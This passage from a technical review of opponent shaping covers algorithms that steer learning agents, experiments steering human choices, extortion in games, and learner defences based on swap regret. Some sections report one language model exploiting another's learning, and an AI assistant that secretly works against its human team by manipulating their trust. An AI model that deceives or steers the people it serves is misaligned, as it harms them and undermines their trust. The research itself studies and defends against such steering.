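Lee and colleagues also trained DUOS against opponents that try to exploit it. Six times, they froze the rule, trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it, added that exploiter to the training pool, and resumed training the rule. Exploiters made up 30 per cent of the opponents in training. In matching pennies, this reduced the amount a new exploiter could gain per round from 0.38 to 0.14 and turned narrow losses to M-FOS and Shaper into wins. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reduction from 0.11 to 0.08 was too small to distinguish from chance.

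A high score and resistance to exploitation can conflict. Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in Chicken with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. This rule averaged 1.81 against the original field of opponents, which did not include Shaper. A rule trained on Chicken averaged 2.11, but it gave way to opponents that drove straight. An exploiter could gain 0.89 per round from it, compared with 0.02 from the prisoner's dilemma rule.

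M-FOS and Shaper show the opposite problem in Chicken. Both had trained only against naive learners, which give way, so they had learned to drive straight. This policy was close to the worst possible against another designer. When M-FOS and Shaper met, they got 0.06 and 0.26 per round, although each would have received 3 if both had swerved.

Lee and colleagues tested each rival method against its published results before including it in their comparison. Their version of COALA-PG learned to exploit naive learners, as reported, but did not reproduce cooperation in a mixed group. No code was available, so their reconstruction may be at fault. They reproduced LOQA's prisoner's dilemma result in only one of three runs with the published settings, and Advantage Alignment's in none of six. Weis and colleagues support the mixed-group explanation with a different method, but several of them also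 worked on COALA-PG, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Language models as designer and learner

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model can steer another that is still learning. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and each chose its move by producing a single token, such as C or D.

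In each trial, the players completed five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The learner updated its weights with PPO after every episode. The designer updated only after all five episodes, so it trained on the payoffs that followed the learner's earlier updates. Its prompt contained the last round's moves as history and a running count of each outcome in the trial as context. The table compares a pair of naive learners with a pair made up of a designer and a naive learner, after 200 to 300 rounds of training.

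| Game | Two naive learners, each | Designer | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The game's payoffs determined whether steering helped or harmed the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly cooperated less. The learner ended with a payoff far below the 1 it could have secured by always defecting. In the stag hunt, the same training method roughly tripled both players' payoffs, because the designer could gain only by getting the learner to hunt stag.

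Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the designer's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it preferred mutual cooperation. The learner, whose payoffs stayed the same, earned 2.86 per round, compared with 1 when two naive learners played each other.

The results held when the learner's initial probability of cooperating was about 25, 50 or 75 per cent. The designer took longer to exploit learners that started out less cooperative, but still limited their payoffs to between 0.01 and 0.07 per round. A naive learner given the same summary of past play didn't produce these results, so the designer's longer training horizon mattered.

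However, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new designer for each type of learner and tested it only with the partner it had trained with, so they didn't test whether a designer could steer an unfamiliar model. Their players also couldn't talk, negotiate or explain their moves, and all the games had two actions per player. The experiment shows that a designer can steer the weights of a small language model through play alone, but not how easily this would happen between the much larger models that companies use as agents.

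### More than two players

Shaping several learners is harder than shaping one, because each of the designer's moves affects all of them. A designer that defects to punish one learner also punishes those that cooperated. Advantage Alignment (Duque et al.) adds up its shaping term over all the learners, so the designer weighs the total effect of each action.

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Shaper to groups of three to five players in four games. A single designer usually raised the group's total payoff above what naive learners achieved by themselves, and did better than LOLA in most cases. But the benefit shrank as the group grew. The designer exploited the others in all the three-player games, while its success varied in larger groups.

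The number of players who must cooperate before anyone benefits matters more than the total number of players. In one game, each player can give something up to protect a shared resource, and everyone benefits if at least three do, whether the group has four players or five. If each player chooses at random, a group of four reaches this threshold 31 per cent of the time and a group of five 50 per cent. The larger group therefore reaches the good outcome more often, which gives the designer more chances to reinforce it.

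Adding designers can raise or lower the total payoff. In Snowdrift, where one player has to clear the road for everyone, additional designers raised it by making it easier to settle which learner would do the work. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were designers, because beyond that they exploited the few remaining learners too heavily. In the stag hunt and the shared-resource game, two designers in a group of three learned to coordinate, with one cooperating and the other free-riding, but larger groups did not.

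Souly and colleagues trained the designers in each group together and selected whole groups by their results, so even in the successful groups, the designers had the advantage of familiar partners. Designers that trained separately may do worse. Khan and colleagues paired designers that had trained only against naive learners in their grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of Shaper earned 16.5 each, but when Shaper was paired with M-FOS, they earned 7.3 and 5.1, and two copies of the designer from *The Good Shepherd* earned nothing.

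## Experiments on steering human learners

Nobody knows a person's exact update rule, so a designer has to steer people using a model of how they learn. In short laboratory games, designers have led people to choose a target option about 70 per cent of the time, even though the alternative gave rewards equally often. Extortion has worked less reliably on people than on artificial learners, because many people refuse to cooperate on unfair terms.

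### Training a designer on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, steered people in three tasks. Their method has three steps:

1. They recorded people doing an ordinary version of the task and fitted a small recurrent network that predicts each choice from the history so far.
2. They froze this network and trained a second one, the designer, to steer it. Training the designer on people directly would have taken far too many games.
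3. They tested the designer on new participants. In two of the tasks, the first network followed each person's choices, and the designer used its internal state as a summary of what that person had learned.

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned 1 cent whenever the chosen square paid out. Before each choice, the designer decided which squares would pay. It had to make each square pay exactly 25 times, so it couldn't steer people to the target square by making it pay more often. The 157 participants still chose the target 70 per cent of the time. The network model, which Dezfouli and colleagues had fitted to 484 other people, chose it 76 per cent of the time.

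The designer did this mainly by hiding the other square's rewards. If a person is 90 per cent likely to choose the target, a reward on the other square counts towards that square's 25 rewards, but the person finds it only one time in ten. To make people favour the target, the designer rewarded it repeatedly at the start. It then rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards for later and hardly changed people's choices. If someone strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. *Attractor Inversion* (2026) used a network with only four internal units to examine trained adversaries. It found that in the bandit task (repeated choices between options with uncertain rewards), the adversaries significantly changed only how people responded to unrewarded choices.

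In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10 per cent of 350 trials. The designer controlled only the timing of the rare shape and didn't see how people responded. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The designer spread the rare shape over the whole task but showed it more often towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

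### The choice engineering competition

The task with two squares comes from a competition that tested whether mathematical models steer people better than psychological principles do. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, reported that a model-based approach won. Entrants could fix the whole schedule of rewards in advance or submit code that reacted to each person's choices. In total, 3,521 people took part, each with one schedule.

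The best fixed schedule, which came from a model called CATIE, led people to the target about 65 per cent of the time. In this model, a person sometimes explores, sometimes repeats the last choice and sometimes follows a recent trend. Otherwise, they choose the option that has given the most reward after similar recent outcomes.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, got a stronger effect with code that reacted to people's choices. Two nearly identical versions led 262 people to choose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. The code relied on the idea that people like regularity and used no fitted model. The target gave a reward on every second choice, then on every third, fourth and fifth, and rewards became more frequent again near the end. If a person tried the other option, the pattern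 stopped until they had returned to the target for a while. The code put the other option's rewards in rounds when the person was about to collect a reward from the target, and left the rest for the final rounds.

Code that responds to people's choices has an advantage over a fixed schedule, so this doesn't show that a psychological principle steers better than a model. Dezfouli and colleagues' designer also responded to choices, and it reached the same 70 per cent with a fitted model. It is also unclear how much the regular pattern contributed, because Shani-Narkiss and colleagues did not test a version that hid rewards in the same way but without the pattern.

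Anyone who always chose the same option would have earned exactly 25 rewards. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' participants also averaged about 25, so they had almost no regret by the ordinary measure, even though they chose the target more than twice as often as the alternative. In this task, therefore, a designer who knows that a learner has no regret still can't predict which option it will favour. The participants did earn less than people who faced the other schedules, who averaged about 29 rewards.

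### Aiming for a selfish or a fair outcome

Dezfouli and colleagues' third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the person received 20 units and could invest any part of them with the designer. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the designer decided what share to pay back. A selfish version of the designer, which played 209 people, aimed to maximise its own earnings. A fair version, which played 155 people, aimed to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. A further 232 people played a program that repaid random amounts.

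The selfish designer started with high repayments, then cut them sharply and paid nothing in the last round. This is much like the employer's plan to pay well at first and then pay nothing. The selfish designer earned significantly more than the fair designer or the random program.

The fair designer left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than either of the others. Repayments alone can't equalize a round in which the person invests less than 5 units, because the person keeps more than 15 and the designer receives less than 15. The designer therefore made large repayments in the early rounds to encourage investment, and later repaid in proportion to what people invested. Each unit invested adds 2 units to the joint total, so aiming for fairness also gave the pair more to share.

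A designer can also exploit trust by giving advice. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), people made a series of decisions in a team with an AI assistant, and gave each member influence according to how much they trusted that member. The assistant was secretly working against the team and used a model of how trust changes to manipulate the team's decisions. It harmed the team whether the model was based on cognitive psychology or fitted to data, although the fitted model predicted trust somewhat better.

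### Why people held out against extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested Press and Dyson's policies on 60 students. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four fixed programs, without knowing that it was a program or how long the game would last. Two programs were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning they rewarded cooperation but took the larger share of any loss when the pair did not fully cooperate.

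The table uses the points from the first section, each worth 10 cents here. The students' payoffs come from their average earnings minus the €10 fee for taking part.

| Points per round | Program | Student | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion, actual result | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Strong extortion, if the student always cooperated | 3.7 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| Strong generosity, actual result | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

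The extortionate programs earned more than their partners but less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extortion and 68 per cent against generosity. Against generosity, cooperation rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. Against extortion, it rose only from 30 to 40 per cent, which could have been chance. A third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

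A learner that followed its payoff would have come to cooperate with the extortionate programs. Always cooperating earned 0.9 points per round more than always defecting against strong extortion, and 0.8 more against strong generosity, so the incentive to cooperate was no weaker under extortion. Students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated, and this suggests that a lack of time to discover the incentive doesn't explain the difference.

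Hilbe and colleagues explain this by arguing that people also cared about fairness. The most profitable behaviour led to equal payoffs against a generous program, but to the most unequal payoffs against an extortionate one. More than half of the students said equality had affected their decisions. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less against strong extortion lost about 0.11 points per round and reduced the program's payoff by 0.29. This ratio is similar to the one in experiments where people pay to punish others.

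Reciprocity probably contributed too. Students cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time otherwise. The extortionate programs defected in the first round and never cooperated after mutual defection, so they would never have cooperated with a student who was waiting for them to do so first. The generous programs started by cooperating. Some of the difference could therefore have arisen even if students had no view about who deserved what.

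People don't always resist extortion. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. This could be because people had more time to learn or because they cared less about being treated unfairly by a machine.

Extortion by other people also had mixed results. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, partners again defected at their own expense, and extortion paid only after the experimenters added a €10 bonus. The partners' resistance didn't make the extortioners more cooperative. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded at extortion only in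 games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

Extortion was more successful in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), where one player could replace a partner. The 13 players in this position who extorted averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the 16 who did not. The extortioners' partners averaged 16.1 cents instead of 22.1, so they lost slightly more than the extortioners gained. The players chose whether to extort, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

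### Helping someone who is still learning what they like

A designer may also want to steer a person for that person's benefit. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a helper that acts for someone who doesn't yet know their own preferences. In each round, the person suggests an option. The helper then chooses that option or a different one, and the person experiences the reward, which the helper can't see. The study used simulated learners instead of human participants, so its results show which learning strategies would make help possible.

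If the person already knows what they like and only makes occasional random mistakes, the helper can choose whatever the person has suggested most often. This can fail if the person is still learning, because the best option might disappoint on an early try. The person then keeps suggesting a mediocre option, the helper keeps choosing it, and neither finds out that the first one is better.

The helper can prevent this by trying every option occasionally, but less often over time, and otherwise following the person's most common suggestion. If the person most often suggests the option with the best average reward so far, the pair's average loss per round then shrinks to zero.

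The easiest learner to help uses a crude strategy called win-stay-lose-shift. It repeats an option that has just given a reward and otherwise switches at random. On its own, it never stops returning to bad options. But when every reward is either 0 or 1, the helper can tell from the learner's next suggestion whether the last option gave a 1. The helper can therefore use the best available learning algorithm as if it had seen the rewards itself. In games with four options and 50 rounds, the pair scored on average 3.5 points less than always choosing the best option would have. The best learner without help fell short by 3.2 points.

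Pairs did better when the person's first few suggestions gave more information about which option was best. A person who learns well alone may therefore be harder to help than one whose choices are more informative. The table shows the change in total reward over 50 rounds when the person had help.

| Simulated learner | Helper knows the learning rule | Helper assumes the person already knows what they like |
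|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| UCL, a model of human choice | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |

Training a helper on the wrong learning rule can also do harm. A helper trained on a nearly optimal learner lowered the reward of three of these four learners. One trained on the learner in the second row raised the reward of all four, so a designer unsure of a person's learning rule may still be able to find a fairly safe model to train on.

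### What people's behaviour implies for the assumed update rule

The mean-based learners in earlier sections would be much easier to steer in the task with two squares. If the designer put all the target's rewards in the first 25 rounds and all the other square's in the last 25, a learner that tracked both squares' totals would choose the target almost every time, because the target's total would stay higher until the end. Dezfouli and colleagues' designer instead had to keep making the target attractive, which suggests that people forget old rewards or keep exploring.

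Q-learning, a standard model of human learning, allows for forgetting by moving its estimate of an option's value part of the way towards each new reward. But it is a poor substitute for a model fitted to people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one designer on Q-learners and another on a network fitted to people. The first led Q-learners to the target 73 per cent of the time, but the network only 58 per cent of the time. The second led Q-learners to the target only 55 per cent of the time.

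Recent studies also give reasons to doubt that simple update rules describe human learning well. *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (2025) reports that a rule with nonlinear updates predicted people's choices better than traditional models in eight of nine datasets. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) question whether a few gradually updated values can summarise a person's past rewards, and argue that people use memory more flexibly. A designer that tracks only such values may therefore miss patterns that affect what a person does next.

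In the extortion experiments, a person's payoffs may include more than money. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes enough may be best-responding when they refuse to cooperate with an extortioner. A designer that counts only money would wrongly conclude that this person learns slowly, and might wait for cooperation that never comes. To steer people in such games, the designer would have to estimate how much they care about fairness as well as how they learn.

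## How a learner can limit steering

A learner can choose an update rule that leaves a designer almost nothing to gain from steering it. If the learner's swap regret vanishes, no designer averages more than the Stackelberg value V in the long run, so the designer may as well commit to one mixed action. However, the learner sometimes gets a lower payoff with such a rule than it would have if it had been steered.

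### Why vanishing swap regret caps the designer

Deng and colleagues proved the cap by sorting the rounds according to the learner's action. Suppose the learner plays b in n(b) rounds, and let x(b) be the designer's average mixed action in those rounds. Let g(b) be how much more per round the learner would have earned there from the best reply to x(b). The best swap replaces every b with the best reply to its own x(b), so

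swap regret = Σ_b n(b) × g(b)

If g(b) is zero, b is a best response to x(b), and the designer averages at most V in those rounds by the definition of V. If g(b) is small, x(b) is close to a mixed action against which b is exactly a best response. The distance is at most proportional to g(b), because a finite number of linear inequalities define the region E_b. The designer therefore averages at most V + K × g(b) in those rounds, where K depends only on the game. (If b is never a best response, g(b) can't fall below some fixed positive number, and a large enough K covers this case too.) Adding up all the rounds gives

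designer's total ≤ VT + K × swap regret

Deng and colleagues' proof, as written, treats the smallest nonzero g(b) as a fixed number, but it could shrink as T grows. Measuring the distance to the region avoids this problem. The bound has the right order because Mansour and colleagues' construction lets a designer collect half of the learner's swap regret.

Ordinary regret does not give this protection. Suppose the learner and the designer play rock-paper-scissors. The learner gets 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, while the designer gets 1 point whenever their choices match. The designer's best commitment is to play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. The learner then earns 1/3 on average from either paper or scissors, and if it plays paper, the designer earns V = 2/3 on average.

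Now suppose the learner rotates through rock, paper and scissors, but switches permanently to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the designer ever fails to match its move. The designer matches it in all 9,000 rounds and earns 9,000 instead of 6,000. The learner earns 0 instead of 3,000. Any single action would also have earned it 0, so it has no regret. But it could have won every round by replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, so its swap regret is 9,000.

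### A learning algorithm as a menu

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes a learning algorithm by the average outcomes it allows. An average outcome is a table of how often each pair of actions occurs. In the table for the rotation above, rock against rock, paper against paper and scissors against scissors each have a frequency of one-third. Such a table is enough to calculate both sides' average payoffs and the learner's regret of either kind.

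The algorithm's menu is the set of average outcomes that a designer can approach in a long enough game, and all mixtures of them. A learner that commits to an algorithm in effect offers the designer this menu, and the designer picks the outcome it likes best. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues assume that the designer knows the algorithm and breaks ties in the learner's favour.

A closed convex set of outcomes is a menu exactly when, for every designer mix x, it contains an outcome in which the designer plays x and the learner independently plays some mix y. The condition is necessary because the designer can play x in every round. It is sufficient because David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem gives the learner a way to keep the average outcome close to such a set. The learner can also add outcomes to an existing menu by agreeing with the designer on a schedule of moves, as in the rotation,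 and returning to its old algorithm if the designer departs from the schedule.

If the learner has no weakly dominated actions, all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, however differently they play from round to round. This menu consists of every outcome in which the designer plays a fixed mix and the learner best-responds, plus mixtures of these outcomes. The designer's payoff from a mixture can't exceed its payoff from the best outcome in it, so the same cap applies. Every other no-regret algorithm's menu contains this one, so a learner can't restrict the designer further by adopting a stricter regret test.

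### Which algorithms are Pareto-optimal

Algorithm A dominates algorithm B if the learner does at least as well with A as with B against every designer, and strictly better against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, but so are infinitely many others.

The test is based on the worst outcomes on the menu. Every no-regret learner has the same worst average payoff, the one it would get in the long run against a designer that only wanted to hurt it. In rock-paper-scissors this payoff is 0. The all-ties outcome also gives the learner 0, and it isn't on the no-swap-regret menu. If the learner removes this outcome, a designer that would have chosen it has to choose another, which can't give the learner less than 0. Removing it therefore never hurts the learner, and raises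 the learner's payoff from 0 to 1/3 against the designer that likes matching.

More generally, a no-regret menu with finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal exactly when its worst outcomes for the learner are those of the no-swap-regret menu. A learner can therefore add to the no-swap-regret menu any no-regret outcome that gives it more than the worst payoff in that menu, and the menu will stay Pareto-optimal. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conjecture that the equivalence also holds for no-regret menus with curved edges.

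Hedge fails this test in some games. An example from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues uses the payoffs of the first job in the section on auctions and contracts. Under the employer's dynamic plan, the worker ended with 0, although it would have gained 1,000 by replacing medium effort with none. A no-regret worker can't end with less than 0, apart from a vanishing average loss. Some other algorithm does at least as well as Hedge against every designer and better against some. That algorithm often isn't a no-swap-regret algorithm, because Hedge's menu may also contain outcomes good for the learner.

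Pareto-optimality alone is a weak reason to choose a learner. In the stag hunt, a learner that always hunts stag is also Pareto-optimal. It earns 0 per round if the designer always hunts hare, while any no-regret learner averages at least 2 in the long run.

The case for no swap regret extends beyond games with a finite list of actions. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) covers games in which each player chooses a point in a polytope, and uses a version of swap regret suited to these games. If an algorithm's regret in this sense can grow in proportion to T, the learner would do strictly better against some designer by using an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T.

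### What the cap can cost the learner

The no-swap-regret menu leaves out some outcomes that both sides would prefer. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) gives the following example, with the designer's payoff first in each cell. The 0.1 in the payoffs for B stands for any small positive number.

| | Learner plays A | Learner plays B | Learner plays C |
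|---|---|---|---|
| Designer plays R | 0, 0 | 0, 7.1 | 3, 7 |
| Designer plays S | 1, 3 | 1, 2.1 | 0, 1 |

The designer wants to play R while the learner plays C. But B always gives the learner a higher payoff than C, so a no-swap-regret learner soon stops playing C, and R then gives the designer a payoff of 0. The designer plays S instead and the learner responds with A, which gives the designer 1 and the learner 3.

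Suppose the learner instead offers to alternate between C and A as long as the designer alternates between R and S, and to switch to a no-swap-regret algorithm otherwise. The designer now averages 2 per round and the learner 5. The learner has no ordinary regret, since always playing B would have averaged 4.6. Over 10,000 rounds, it accepts a swap regret of 500 and earns 20,000 more. The worker in the second employment example also gained by accepting swap regret.

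To make such an offer, the learner needs some idea of what the designer wants. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues assume that the designer is one of k types with known probabilities. The learner assigns an average outcome to each type, choosing the assignment that maximises its own expected payoff under three conditions:

- the learner has no regret in any of the outcomes
- no type prefers another type's outcome to its own
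- each type gets at least its own Stackelberg value

The last condition is needed because a designer can always reject the offer and get its Stackelberg value from the fallback algorithm. The conditions are all linear, so a computer can find the best assignment in time polynomial in the size of the game and the number of types. No other no-regret learner can do better than this assignment against this mix of designers. A learner that knows nothing about what the designer wants has more reason to stay with the no-swap-regret menu.

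The learner may do better still by giving up the no-regret guarantee. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, gives a learner regret of 2 per round, so a no-regret learner cannot sustain it. Without the guarantee, however, finding the best algorithm is much harder. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' method runs in polynomial time only if the size of the game or the number of types is fixed. They also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a learner can hold each type to a given payoff.

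A learner that wants the best guarantee against the worst type can use an efficient method. The learner starts with a very high target for its own payoff. For each type, it finds the outcome the type likes best among those that meet the target, and tries to hold the type to the payoff from that outcome. If the designer's play shows that this is impossible, the learner lowers its target by ε and starts again. The target never falls more than ε below the best achievable guarantee.

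### Several learners facing one designer

When there is more than one learner, each running its own no-swap-regret algorithm doesn't guarantee the cap. In D'Andrea's second game, for example, the learners earn 1 each by matching, while the designer earns 1 only when the first learner goes left and the second goes right.

Suppose the designer has two actions that don't affect anyone's payoff. While the designer alternates between them, the learners cycle through left-left, right-right and left-right. Otherwise, the learners always choose the same side as each other. Neither learner has any swap regret, and each can switch to an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm if the other departs from the pattern. The designer averages 1/3 by alternating and 0 from any fixed mix.

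Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, call a group of algorithms jointly non-manipulable if no designer can gain in the long run by varying its play instead of repeating its best fixed mix. Earlier work had achieved this for several learners only in auctions of a single item. Collina and colleagues' algorithms achieve it in any finite game, while each learner also has no swap regret. The learners know one another's payoffs but not the designer's, and they randomise independently. In each round, they do the following:

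1. They add up the differences between what has happened in each earlier round and that round's target.
2. They imagine a designer whose only aim is to increase this accumulated difference, and compute a Nash equilibrium of the game they would play with it.
3. Each learner plays its part of the equilibrium. The whole equilibrium, including the imagined designer's part, becomes the target for this round.

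Every target is an outcome in which the learners best-respond to one another and to a fixed designer mix. The imagined designer already increases the accumulated difference as much as it can, so the real designer can't increase it more. The difference can be treated as a vector whose squared length grows by at most 2 per round, so after T rounds the average outcome is within √(2/T) of the set of permitted outcomes, or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. A further step lets a designer reach each target outcome with a fixed mix, so it has no long-run reason to vary its play.

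But computing a Nash equilibrium in every round can take far too long in large games. Collina and colleagues proved that learners can't avoid this difficulty in general. In their proof, the designer has one action for each learner action, with a payoff equal to whatever that learner would gain by switching to the learner action. The designer can therefore profit whenever the learners are away from equilibrium. To keep the designer's average payoff close to zero, the learners must spend many rounds near an equilibrium. A fast algorithm for doing this would also give a fast way to find equilibria, but most researchers believe that no fast way exists. The proof assumes that the designer sees the learners' mixed actions before moving, but a real marketplace owner may not have this information.

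### Learners with a budget

A bidder with a fixed advertising budget has a different problem, because money it spends now is not available later. Suppose a learner can afford 5,000 purchases, and the designer sells only apples for 5,000 rounds and then only pears for 5,000 more. An apple is worth 0.5 to the learner. A pear is worth either 1 or nothing, and the learner doesn't know which while apples are on sale. If it buys 2,500 apples, it ends up 1,250 points behind the better of "always buy apples" and "always buy pears", whatever pears turn out to be worth. Buying more or fewer apples makes the shortfall larger for one of the two pear values. No learner with a budget can therefore guarantee vanishing regret, let alone vanishing swap regret.

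Fikioris and colleagues showed that such a learner can still limit how much the designer earns. Their benchmark is the most the designer could earn per round from a fixed mix of actions if the learner replied as well as its average budget allowed. If the designer also has a budget, the benchmark lets it commit to two phases, because it may gain by spending heavily in one and little in the other. Against their algorithm, any designer earns at most T times the benchmark over T rounds, plus a term of order √T. If the designer and learner have three actions each and the learner can spend 0.4 per round, this term is about 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

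In each round, the learner draws a forecast of the payoffs and costs of its actions and plays the best mix that fits its budget. If the best action costs 1 and the budget is 0.4 per round, it might play that action 40 per cent of the time and a free action otherwise. If it has spent too much so far, it plays the free action until its spending is back within budget.

To prevent manipulation, the forecasts have to be right on average for each response the learner gives, with each different mix of actions counted as a separate response. Without budgets, such forecasts would also give the learner low regret. With a budget, a learner could forecast costs too high in some rounds and too low in others, play the same cautious action each time, and never discover that a better action fits the budget on average. Fikioris and colleagues therefore add a check on errors in the cost forecasts, giving them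 more weight when extra budget would be more valuable. The learner then also has regret of order √T over T rounds whenever the designer keeps to a fixed mix. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and doesn't need to know the game in advance.

### Misreporting to one's own learner

People often use a learning agent that someone else built, and they can choose only what to tell it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, showed that telling it the truth may not be best for the user. The agent does well against the other agents' moves, but those moves depend on how it plays.

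In one of their games, a user earns 1 from Top and 2 from Bottom if the other agent plays Left, and 3 from Top and 4 from Bottom if it plays Right. An agent given these payoffs learns to play Bottom, the other agent learns to reply with Left, and the user earns 2. If the user instead tells the agent that Top earns 5 against Left, the agent plays Top half the time on average, the other agent plays Right three-quarters of the time, and the user's true payoff rises to 3. The lie works like a Stackelberg commitment because it makes the agent play an action it would otherwise avoid. If both users misreport, their payoffs can approach 3 and 4, and both do better than if both had told the truth.

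Misreporting can also leave everyone worse off. In another example, two firms each tell an agent their production cost, and the agents learn how much to produce. The true cost is 0.5 per unit, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity.

| Reported costs | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.67 |
| Firm 1 reports 0.375, firm 2 reports 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.63 |
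| Both report 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.60 |

If firm 1 reports a low cost, its agent produces more and firm 2's agent responds by producing less. When both firms do this, each earns 28 per cent less in equilibrium than if both had told the truth, though buyers pay a lower price. In games like matching pennies, either user can gain by being the only one to misreport, but when both misreport in equilibrium, their payoffs are the same as if both had told the truth.

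These results hold for every kind of no-regret agent in the games Kolumbus and Nisan studied. Choosing an algorithm with no swap regret therefore doesn't remove a user's reason to misreport.

### Punishing learners that don't cooperate

*Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) treats the choice of learning algorithm as a game between the people who deploy the learners. Clifton and Riché looked for algorithms that lead to a high total payoff and that neither side would gain by replacing. Their proposal, learning tit-for-tat, applies tit-for-tat to how the other player learns. The learner trains one policy to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and another to minimise the other player's reward. After each episode, it tests whether the other player's moves fit those of a learner that is also maximising the sum. If they don't, it punishes the other player by using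 the second policy for one episode.

Clifton and Riché tested the method in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the section on LOLA, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. They also built an exploiter that simulates the test and defects only when the simulation predicts that it will pass. The table shows average payoffs over 4,000 rounds. The strict learner punishes on weaker evidence than the lenient one, and the exploiter in the table simulates the lenient test.

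| Learner | Other player | Learner's payoff | Other player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Lenient | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Lenient | Exploiter | −1.41 | −0.98 |
| Strict | Strict | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| Strict | Exploiter | −0.91 | −1.81 |

The exploiter gains only slightly more from the lenient learner than it would by cooperating, and with standard errors of up to 0.1, the difference could be due to chance. The lenient learner's loss is clearer. Strictness protects the learner but seems to reduce cooperation between two strict learners, probably through false alarms. In longer runs, every pairing in the table reached mutual cooperation. The learner also punished a naive selfish learner effectively but earned little while doing so.

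Unlike the cap from vanishing swap regret, this protection is unproven, and it requires much more agreement in advance. Both sides have to accept the same measure of total welfare and recognise the same ways of learning to maximise it. Each learner also has to know the other's rewards. If they relied on reports instead, each could gain by misreporting its rewards to shift the cooperative policy in its favour. Clifton and Riché leave that problem open.
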